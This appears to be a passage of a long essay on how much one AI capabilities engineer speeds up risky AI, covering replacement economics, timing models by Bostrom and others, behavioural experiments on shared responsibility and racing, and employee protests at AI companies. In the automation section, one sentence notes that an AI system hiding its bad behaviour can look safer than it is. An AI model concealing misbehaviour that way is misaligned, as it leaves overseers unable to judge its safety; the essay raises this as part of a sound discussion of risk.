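Company accounts would be more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers track how many researchers they employ, how they use their computing, and what share of their research spending goes on capital such as chips. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the share they spend on people is a rough estimate of *L*. A company that spent $1 on researchers for every $4 on computing would have an *L* of about 0.2.

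A shortage of chips doesn't help this engineer's defence, because her job is to get more out of each chip. Suppose that computing accounts for the other 0.6 of progress and that her company has a third of the frontier's computing. She finds a way to do 1% more research on the same chips, a month before a colleague would have found it. That brings AI forward by 0.6 × 1/3 × 1% × 1/12 of a year, or about 88 minutes. This is almost seven times the 13 minutes in the first example, though few engineers would make such an improvement every year.

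### Unequal researchers

The 42 minutes is an average, before accounting for replacement, and individual researchers differ widely. The 80,000 Hours career guide quotes research finding that the most prolific tenth of people in a field produce about half of all contributions, and the less prolific half about 15%. If AI research is similar, someone in the top tenth brings AI forward by about three and a half hours a year, and someone in the bottom half by about 13 minutes.

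A newcomer who can't predict how productive she will be should base her estimate on the mean output of people like her, not the median, because she has a small chance of being exceptional. But past output may exaggerate how much individual researchers differ. A researcher with a strong team and plenty of chips owes part of her output to those advantages, which her replacement would inherit.

The calculation also treats all 5,000 researchers as one team. If three developers of equal size instead kept their methods secret, work at the leading company would count for about three times as much, and work at the other two would matter mainly by putting pressure on the leader.

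### Replacement as supply and demand

The engineer can make a first estimate of replacement by considering only the post she would fill. Suppose she would stay for three years, and that if she declined, the post would stay empty for three months before the company hired someone who got 80% as much done. The company would lose three months of her work and a fifth of the other 33 months, or 9.6 months in all, so about 27% of her contribution would go unreplaced.

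But the person she beats to the job will work somewhere else. If he joins a rival developer, AI research as a whole gains almost a full researcher when she accepts, even though her own company would have replaced most of her work. If he goes to a bank, the gain is smaller. He may also take a job that a third person would otherwise have had, so the calculation has to cover more than one job.

Economists would deal with the whole chain through supply and demand. When one more person is willing to do the work, pay falls very slightly. Companies hire a few more people as a result, and some of those already in the field leave it. The fraction of a researcher that the field gains is

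*D / (D + S)*.

When pay rises by 1%, the number of researchers companies want falls by *D*%, and the number of qualified people who want the work grows by *S*%. If *D* is 0.6 and *S* is 1.4, the field gains 0.3 of a researcher, so replacement is 70%, as in the example. If qualified people are so scarce that *S* is only 0.2, the field gains 0.75 of a researcher. If companies would hire the same number of people whatever they had to pay, *D* is zero and replacement is complete.

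Real values would be hard to estimate, because budgets, salaries and the number of trained people have all been changing at once. Replacement probably increases with time, however. Only a few people can now tune a training run across tens of thousands of chips, but higher pay would lead more people to learn how over the next five years. The engineer's refusal would therefore slow research more in the first year than in the fifth.

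### What the pay offers of 2025 imply

Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times later reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted about $250 million over four years to join Meta. A company would have no reason to pay about $60 million a year if it could get equally good work for $1 million. So the companies probably believe that researchers who get such offers are hard to replace.

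If pay is proportional to contribution, and the average researcher costs $1 million a year, a person who earns 60 times as much brings AI forward by about 42 hours for each year of work, before accounting for replacement. This estimate may be far too high, because a company also gains by taking a researcher away from a competitor. When someone moves from OpenAI to Meta, the field has no more researchers than before. Executives can also overpay, and a researcher may be worth that much to a company because she improves a product, even if she does little to advance the frontier.

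The engineer's salary is much lower than the largest offers of 2025. OpenAI advertised a similar post at up to $500,000, which suggests that it expected to find several people who could do the job. The largest offers are therefore not evidence that she is irreplaceable, though the researchers who received them can't easily claim that someone else would have done the same work.

The table shows how much reasonable guesses can differ. It still assumes that a year's delay cuts the risk by 1 point and that arrival a year earlier saves 6 million lives.

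| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share, *L* | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Her output compared with the average | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Part not replaced, *u* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| How much sooner AI arrives per year worked | 19 seconds | 13 minutes | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| Expected deaths from earlier arrival | 48 | 1,920 | 26,400 |
| Lives saved by earlier benefits | 4 | 144 | 1,980 |

The high estimate is 550 times the low one. Values in the middle aren't necessarily more likely, because the guesses are correlated. A very productive engineer is usually harder to replace, so if the number in the second row is high, the one in the third should probably be high too.

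### When AI writes much of the code

Forethought notes that Google's chief executive said in late 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. By early 2026 the figure was 50%, according to Chan and colleagues. These percentages are weak evidence of how much of the research AI does, since people may still choose the experiments, check the code and decide what the results mean.

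How much a human researcher speeds up AI depends on how AI systems fit in with her work. If they do the work of 5,000 extra researchers and can do everything she does, her share of the labour halves and she brings AI forward by 21 minutes a year instead of 42. If they make every researcher twice as productive, her share stays the same and she still brings AI forward by 42 minutes a year. If they take over the coding but are bad at judging which experiments are worth running, people with good judgement become the bottleneck and each of them has a larger effect.

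Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that AI will perhaps double the speed of research engineering at frontier companies by early 2027. With an *L* of 0.4, doubling all research labour would speed up progress by about 32%, and doubling the speed of engineering alone would have a smaller effect. On these numbers, AI is unlikely to make the engineer's own work irrelevant by then.

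Her work could also improve the systems her colleagues use for research. If she helps make a model that lets every frontier researcher get 0.01% more done, that brings AI forward by another 21 minutes for each year they use it. This is half of an average researcher's direct contribution before adjusting for replacement. Over several years of use, someone who builds coding tools might speed up AI more this way than through her direct contribution.

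Automation also affects how much harm each minute of lost preparation does. Chan and colleagues say it "remains unclear" whether faster progress would be beneficial overall. AI might help researchers find defences, but Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because it is harder to measure. For example, a system that hides its bad behaviour can look safer than it is. If capability research speeds up and safety research doesn't, losing a minute of preparation could do more harm than it does now.

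### Two published estimates

One simple model applies similar arithmetic to people who try to reduce the danger. It counts in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Its main version assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that reaching the ideal would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having nobody. Each extra person helps less than the one before, because the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of workers. One more career then averts

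*0.2 × ln(352/351) / ln(100,001)*,

or about 49 microdooms. If one microdoom corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now, that career saves about 390,000 lives in expectation.

The result depends heavily on the size of the workforce. With 1,500 people instead of 350, the same formula gives about 12 microdooms. A linear version, in which growth from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, gives about 10. A third version assumes that the existing workforce lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of its members account for 90% of that reduction. Workers then avert 286 microdooms on average, but the typical worker averts only 31. The average is the whole reduction divided by the number of workers, so it may be far above what one more person would add.

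In the worked example, the capability engineer added about 0.24 microdooms a year, or roughly 5 in 20 years. A safety career that averted 49 would offset the harm from about ten careers like hers. But the comparison favors safety work, because the microdooms model doesn't subtract what a replacement would have achieved and assumes that the work does no accidental harm. Still, the comparison suggests that an engineer who could do either job should count the safety work she gives up as part of the downside of taking the capability job.

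*A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* applies a back-of-the-envelope calculation (BOTEC) to a much smaller project, a tool to automate some coding. The machine-learning engineer who was building it doubted that it could do significant harm. The paper assumes 400 hours of work and estimates that, by making advanced AI arrive sooner, the project would shorten the lives of existing people by about 17 years in total, or about 370 hours for every hour of work.

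For a full year of work, this comes to about 85 years of life. The 1,900 expected deaths in the worked example amount to about 77,000 years if each person loses 40, or about 900 times as much. Part of the gap may be due to comparing a typical small project with work at a frontier developer. In the discussion of *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project*, one reader argued that the danger comes mainly from pushing the frontier forward, and that an average project might even slow AI down by distracting people. The author agreed that an average for all projects might therefore be a poor guide to this one. If the engineer would otherwise work at a major developer, building her own tool might do less harm.

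Another reader objected that any project looks bad if one counts only its harms. The author replied that no benefit of this project seemed likely to come close to the harm, but then noticed a problem with the calculation. If nobody can do anything to make AI safer, *R* in the formula would be zero, delay would only postpone the benefits, and speeding AI up seems good.

### The case for not waiting long

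The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped publicise the dangers of superintelligence, but he has since argued that a long delay could be worse than a considerable risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

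He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means an average of 1,400 more years. With a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*,

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk falls to one third.

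The engineer isn't choosing between now and never, so Bostrom's model of delay is more relevant to her. It gives people a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence and a 1 in 1,400 chance afterwards, while safety research steadily lowers the risk of the launch. It follows from his formula that waiting a little longer pays only while the risk is falling, per year, by more than

*(1/40) × (1 − p) − 1/1,400*,

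where *p* is the present risk of catastrophe. At a risk of 10%, this is about 2.2 percentage points, and at 20% it is about 1.9. In the worked example a year's delay cut the risk by only 1 point, so on Bostrom's model the engineer would do more good than harm by bringing AI forward.

But this threshold relies on the simplifying assumption that 1 in 40 people die every year. That would mean 200 million deaths annually, whereas the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. A constant death rate gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the next few years. With the actual number of deaths, the threshold for a short delay at a risk of 10% is about 0.6 points, and the engineer's work is harmful again.

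The table compares these thresholds with the one in the worked example. If a year's delay cuts the risk by more than the figure shown, bringing AI forward does net harm.

| What a year's delay would cost | Threshold for *R*, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 6 million lives | 0.075 |
| All 62 million lives lost in a year, counted equally | 0.78 |
| 1,400-year lifespans for those who die, with 62 million deaths a year and 10% risk | 0.6 |
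| The same, with Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40 | 2.2 |

The value of *R* is therefore crucial, and it is easy to confuse with the total risk. If the risk is 10% and each year of preparation removes a tenth of it, *R* starts at 1 percentage point. Someone can think a catastrophe is very likely and still put *R* near zero because she expects extra time to achieve nothing. Surveys in which researchers estimate the chance of a catastrophe can't settle the value of *R*, since they don't measure how much a delay would help.

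According to the tables in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once when the initial risk is 5%, wait about eight months when it is 20%, and wait more than nine years when it is 50%. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. Without safety progress, it is best to launch at once even when the risk is 95%, but not when it is 99%.

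Critics can object to how the model values lives. According to a footnote, the risk can mean either the chance that everyone dies or the expected fraction of people who die. On the second reading, killing 97% of humanity would be worthwhile if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years, since 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, which is more than 40. Few people would accept this. Bostrom observes that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He therefore tries a version in which extra years matter less as lives get longer, which lengthens many of the delays but leaves most fairly short.

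He also notes that the best launch date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and would usually gain from an earlier launch, while healthy young people have more reason to wait. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI might kill him before he is 65, although at 58 he should by this reasoning be in more of a hurry than the average person.

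### What this means for one engineer

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. On this view the engineer might do good by helping AGI arrive sooner, since that leaves more time for the pause.

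The argument works only if the pause happens. Bostrom says the leading developer could use its lead to pause, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. An engineer who speeds up training helps her company reach AGI sooner but doesn't control whether it then pauses. If she expects it to deploy AGI as soon as it can, she shouldn't count the safety benefit of a pause. And if her work speeds up all developers equally, it doesn't lengthen anyone's lead.

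Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, simplified the paper's message to "we should go for it" in a heading in *Import AI 445*. Bostrom is more cautious and says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need AGI, for example, could make a much longer delay worthwhile. Similarly, *B* should include only the lives that more capable AI would save, not those that doctors could save by making better use of existing systems.

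Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including that it might push development into secret military programmes, need a powerful enforcement apparatus, or turn into a permanent ban. These are serious objections to a badly designed treaty, but they hardly apply to one person who turns down a job. Like 80,000 Hours, he also worries that slower research now could mean more sudden progress later. That concern could apply to her in a small way, and it would lower *R* and could even make it negative.

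### Future generations and artificial successors

All these calculations count only people alive now. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of this approach suggested that concern for existing people may be one component of a more complex ethics, and so worth studying separately. That is a fair reason to do the calculation, but the engineer also needs to know what the result is when the other components are included.

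If human extinction would also prevent countless future lives, a year's delay does very little harm by comparison. The main reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that danger against the safety gained by waiting. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that yearly risk is 0.1% and the risk from AI is 10%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points. Binder was nevertheless surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. He also found that selfish people should accept even bigger risks, presumably because they care only about their own lifespans.

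The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that this case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave no civilisation, but AI systems that replaced humanity could build one. If their lives were as valuable as human lives, the long-term future would lose little value. The remaining harm would be the deaths of people now alive, and Barnett thinks many of those people have good reason to want AI soon because it might extend their lives. He suggests that acceleration is the more practical choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%.

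People who replied to Barnett objected that he had no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and that AI systems probably won't care about the same things people do. He answered that, given the uncertainty, such a civilisation might equally be better. He also pointed out that "human values" vary widely, and that an argument for protecting them would sound parochial if one replaced the phrase with "North American values".

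To see how much Barnett's argument needs, suppose that an AI civilisation would be worth half as much as a human one, with the same 0.1% yearly risk from other causes and a 10% risk from AI. The threshold then rises from 0.09 to only about 0.19 points. For it to reach 1 point, the AI civilisation would have to be worth about 90% as much as a human one. Someone who relies on this argument therefore has to think that AI systems would have nearly as much moral value as people, at least on average across the possibilities.

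Even then, not knowing whether AI systems can feel anything is a reason to wait, because people might find out before a replacement they can't undo. Barnett's 15% figure is a total risk, so the engineer can't use it as the value of *R*.

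## Experiments on shared responsibility, replacement and racing

The engineer's expected harm is smaller if she is unlikely to be pivotal or if someone else would do her work. Economists have tested how much these two facts influence people when real money is at stake. The participants, mostly students and members of the public rather than AI researchers, faced simplified versions of her choice.

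### Ten euros or a mouse

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered people in Bonn €10 to let a mouse die. The 252 participants, most of them students, watched a video of mice dying as gas filled their cage, and learned that the mouse was young and healthy and would live for about two years if they saved it. Of these, 124 decided alone and 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone in a group who chose the money received €10 whatever the others did, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice died.

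Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. If groups made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time, so the evidence is moderately strong. Mice died much more often in groups, where none survived, but most of that difference is due to the rule that a group's mice lived only if all eight members refused the money. Even if group members had taken the money only as often as people deciding alone, all eight would have refused in 0.54⁸, or 0.7%, of groups.

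A group member who refused could save the mice only if the other seven refused as well. Since 41.4% refused, the chance of this was about 0.414⁷, or 0.21%. Refusing therefore saved about 0.0021 × 8 ≈ 0.017 mice in expectation, whereas a person deciding alone could save one mouse for certain. Although the engineer has a motive to play down her influence, about half the group members greatly overestimated theirs, putting their chance of being pivotal above 10%.

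Participants who gave lower estimates of their chance of being pivotal were more likely to take the money (rank correlation −0.54, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). But 17.9% of those who put their chance at zero refused it.

Falk and colleagues fitted a model in which some people refuse whatever the odds. The rest take the money if it is worth more to them than the moral cost of eight deaths multiplied by the chance of being pivotal. The model assumes that they make this expected-harm calculation and does not test whether they do. It estimates that 13.6% of participants would always refuse, and it implies that only 8.9% would kill eight mice for €10 if they decided alone. Comparing 46.0% with 58.6% may therefore understate the effect of deciding in a group, because the people who decided alone were choosing whether to kill only one mouse.

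By the same estimates, the average participant considered eight deaths as bad as losing about €71. If everyone in a group had refused, they would on average have been better off by their own standards, much as two players who both race in a prisoner's dilemma would have been better off if neither had raced.

Participants gave their estimates just after choosing, so some who took the money may have lowered their estimates to excuse themselves. To check for this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to predict what participants would do in a second experiment. On average, their estimates were close to the participants'. This is some evidence against excuse-making, but the averages could also match if people who took the money estimated too low and those who refused estimated too high.

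### Keeping money from a charity

The second experiment repeated the first with a different harm. Its 481 participants could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, one selfish choice cancelled the group's €120 donation. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups, and no group saved its donation. This replicated the first result, though the same researchers ran both experiments.

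Participants then had an unexpected second round. Selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups whose members had just learned that the donation was lost, but by less than one point among people who decided alone. Seeing a sacrifice achieve nothing seems to make people less willing to repeat it.

In another version, 240 people decided one after another, and each knew what the earlier members of their group had chosen. In the first round, about 32% took the money when the donation was intact, and about 95% did once someone had cancelled it. Only two of the 30 groups saved their donation. Of the people who went first, 43.3% took the money in the first round and 76.7% in the second. By then, most of those who had refused had seen later members cancel the donation anyway.

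An engineer who joins while a release is still in doubt is like someone early in the line. Once the company has announced the release, a new engineer is more like someone who arrives after the donation has gone, although the company can still cancel the release.

### When a competitor would take the deal

In a market, when someone turns down a deal for moral reasons, a competitor may take it instead. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran a series of experiments to test whether people use this possibility to justify acting selfishly. They call this justification the replacement excuse.

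*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), an earlier working paper, reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. When there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could do so in their place. The published article says only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the effect of the excuse. If the pattern holds more widely, the excuse should be especially tempting in work on AI capabilities, because experts disagree about whether that work is wrong.

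A later experiment suggests that a norm may not be enough. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman let people profit from trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. There was a norm against this kind of behaviour. Of 1,022 participants asked about keeping €1 instead of donating €1.50, 841 called it socially inappropriate.

The study compared three markets. In the first, each trader could trade one unit per period. The second was scaled up so that each could trade three. In both, a trader who held back could reduce the total number of units traded. In the third, any trader could serve the whole market, so no single trader's refusal could prevent a trade. In this third market, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did relatively large harm, compared with 16% in the first and 32% in the second. Yet participants disapproved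 of trading to about the same degree in all three markets, so those in the third still recognised the norm against it but were less likely to follow it.

To test whether the least scrupulous traders had taken over the third market, Ziegler and colleagues formed a market of people who all had roughly average moral concerns. Trade was just as heavy. They also gave some traders selected information from earlier sessions. Traders whom this information led to expect more trading by others traded more themselves. This is better evidence that beliefs about replacement affect behaviour than the estimates in the mouse experiment, because here the researchers changed the beliefs.

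Even reminding people that someone else might act in their place may have some effect. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) surveyed 2,414 people in Germany about three purchases. In one, participants chose between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train ticket with far lower emissions. The researchers selected one participant in five at random and carried out one of that person's choices, either paying out the money saved or donating to a project that cuts emissions. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might.

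In the preliminary results, such statements led to more selfish choices, especially for travel and clothing. They also made participants think that selfish choices were more common. A different statement, that the seat might stay empty, had a stronger effect. The engineer may hear something similar, that it would be a waste not to use chips the company has already paid for.

In another experiment on carbon emissions, Holzmann (2026) found that total harm rose when a consumer who held back could be replaced. The results were more consistent with consumers actually being replaced than with people behaving differently because they expected to be replaced. As with the mice, a group can do more harm even if its members are no more selfish than before.

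In an earlier mouse experiment, which Falk and Szech published in 2013, 45.9% of people were willing to kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, but 75.9% were willing to do so in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result but attributed it to repeated play, because people in the market had made many decisions and the others had made only one. This objection doesn't apply to the later comparison between individuals and groups, in which everybody chose once.

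### A race for a £2 prize

A rival company can replace one that drops out, and it can also respond to what a company still in the race does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied such responses in an online game. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

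Each player represented a company and raced against one opponent. In each round, both chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead then won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

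A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose every point. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk. The loser faced no such risk.

The table gives the average number of points a player could expect if neither player ever changed their choice.

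| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

At 60% and 90%, this is an assurance game, because each player does best by matching the other. At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the other player does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones.

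From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. They chose it this often at 90% even though two players who always did so would expect 7 points each instead of 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare a 60% risk with a 90% risk and expected the higher risk to make people more careful, but it made no detectable difference. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. The higher rate of Unsafe choices in that version is weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version, and the difference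 in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in analyses that adjusted for nationality and other traits.

### The rival's last move and falling behind

The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a player's rate of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 70%. But in a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined towards Unsafe overall, the link was weaker and just missed statistical significance.

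If companies behave the same way, a careful company that starts taking risks to keep up may make its rival less careful too, which would weaken the race defence.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one analysis, each step a player was behind raised her odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. In a similar analysis that left out players' first choices, the effect was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

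They then built a model of a population whose members imitate strategies that earn more. It has four strategies:

- always play Safe
- always play Unsafe
- start with Safe, then copy the opponent's last move
- start with Unsafe, then copy the opponent's last move.

When imitation is strong, always playing Unsafe spreads if the maximum risk is 10%. Starting Unsafe and then copying the opponent spreads if it is 60%, and starting Safe and then copying spreads if it is 90%. Always playing Safe never does well, because an opponent can play Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win by half a step at very little risk.

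Starting Safe succeeds at 90% only because the loser of the race in this game avoids any setback, whereas a company couldn't escape an AI catastrophe by coming second. Against an Unsafe opponent, a player who starts Safe and then copies its opponent stays half a step behind and loses.

The version of the model that best fits the data has much weaker imitation. A player comparing her strategy with one that earns 50 more points would switch about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so participants' choices were noisy. The model shows how copying could keep Unsafe play going among people who don't especially like risk. But the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how participants behaved, so the fit isn't an independent test.

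Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people take more risks. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game doesn't test the moral question raised by the experiments with mice and donations, which is whether people will harm others when refusing may achieve nothing.

### From participants to AI staff

The engineer differs from these participants in ways that could make her more or less willing to contribute to harm. She stands to gain several hundred thousand dollars a year rather than €10, which may make an excuse more attractive. But her name is on her work, while the participants in Bonn collected their money in sealed envelopes. They also knew what harm they would do, whereas she may believe that her work will do more good than harm. And she has months to talk to colleagues and perhaps organise a joint refusal, which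 none of the group members could do.

The mouse experiment also resembles competition between companies more than the situation of one company's staff. One person's choice was enough to kill all the mice, and one careless company might be enough to cause a catastrophe. But one willing engineer can't build a frontier model alone, so a refusal by a large minority of a company's staff could still have an effect.

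An experiment also cannot settle whether a person ought to refuse when refusing would not change the outcome. Group members who took the money because they expected someone else to take it were right, since somebody took it in every group. If they acted wrongly, it was for a reason that doesn't depend on changing the outcome, such as complicity. The replacement excuse is popular, but that is no evidence that it is a good one, and the traders in the vaccine experiment used it while still regarding the trades as inappropriate.

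## How companies have responded to staff and rivals

Many of the arguments so far rest on two assumptions. One is that companies make large, all-or-nothing decisions with enough of a buffer that no single person changes the outcome. The other is that rivals' behaviour settles those decisions, whatever the staff think. The engineer can't test these assumptions by experimenting on her employer, but she can look at what companies did when staff objected, when something went wrong or when they feared a rival.

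The evidence consists of a few cases at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody can know what the company would have done without the protest or the accident. Most of what outsiders know about the companies' reasons also comes from the companies, which have an interest in how those reasons sound.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Gizmodo and The Intercept first reported the contract in March 2018. According to The Intercept (2018), nearly a dozen employees resigned, several thousand signed an open letter of protest, and more than 700 academics signed another. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

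There is fairly good evidence that the protest influenced Greene's decision. Three people at the meeting said she told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). She had a motive to let employees think they had won, but the timing is also consistent with their having had an influence, since Google gave way within three months. The press and the academics were also putting pressure on Google, so the employees weren't the only cause. The contract was also worth only $9 million, though Google had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

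Google could either renew the contract or let it end, and the protesters probably had many more signatures than they needed to stop the renewal. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports about 4,000 signatures, and one fewer would hardly have changed Google's decision. The person who told reporters about the contract may have changed the outcome, because without the news there would have been no letter to sign. That is less likely if a colleague would have talked to a reporter a few weeks later anyway.

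The work continued after Google withdrew. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), a senior Google executive wrote that another technology company would take over the project and run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. So the new company may have undone much of the protest's effect on drone warfare, apart from any delay during the handover.

The protest had a longer effect on Google's own rules. Later in 2018, the company published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons. It removed that passage in February 2025, as Love, Solon and Alba reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025). Google announced its new principles in a post, *Responsible AI*, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and did not mention the dropped pledge. Competition was therefore part of the stated reason, but Google had earlier given up the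 Maven contract even though other technology giants wanted it.

In 2026 Google faced a similar protest after it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The table compares the two cases, and its 2026 figures come from *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

| | 2018 | 2026 (to early May) |
|---|---|---|
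| Staff signatures | About 4,000 | Close to 600 at first, later about 1,000 |
| Other companies | Several wanted the contract | OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic had refused |
| Google's response | Let the contract expire | Kept the agreement |

An employee who had resigned from Google over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and that after 2018 the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that workers used for organising. A researcher at Google DeepMind said that some colleagues hadn't even heard of the letter. Refusing had also become expensive for companies. When Anthropic rejected the terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

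The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Google could argue in 2026 that its rivals had already agreed. But OpenAI and xAI signed only after Anthropic had refused, and a company can hold out even after its rivals have agreed. In early May, Anthropic was still rejecting the terms and challenging the Pentagon's response in court.

A protest too small to stop a contract may still change its terms, as OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon suggests. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter urging their companies to resist the military's demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI signed a deal anyway. After dissent among its staff and a customer boycott, Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of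 it.

### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff had more success when nearly all of them acted together. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

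The staff's threat to leave was probably an important cause of Altman's return, since OpenAI would have been worth little without its employees. But Microsoft and other investors also wanted him back, so it is hard to say whether the letter alone would have been enough.

Most signers could not have changed the result on their own. If 500 signatures would have been enough, the letter had more than 200 to spare. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had much more influence. He was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, but he then signed the letter demanding that the board reverse its decision.

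In this case, a rival's behaviour strengthened the employees' position. Microsoft had offered to hire all of them, so their threat to leave was believable and would have been fairly painless to carry out. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that the crisis had put in doubt. An engineer who wanted her colleagues to stop capability work would be asking for a much bigger sacrifice, because they would have to give up their research, at least for a time, while OpenAI's staff could have continued theirs at Microsoft.

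### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 employees of several competing companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter mentioned earlier. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

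The statement had 1,324 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

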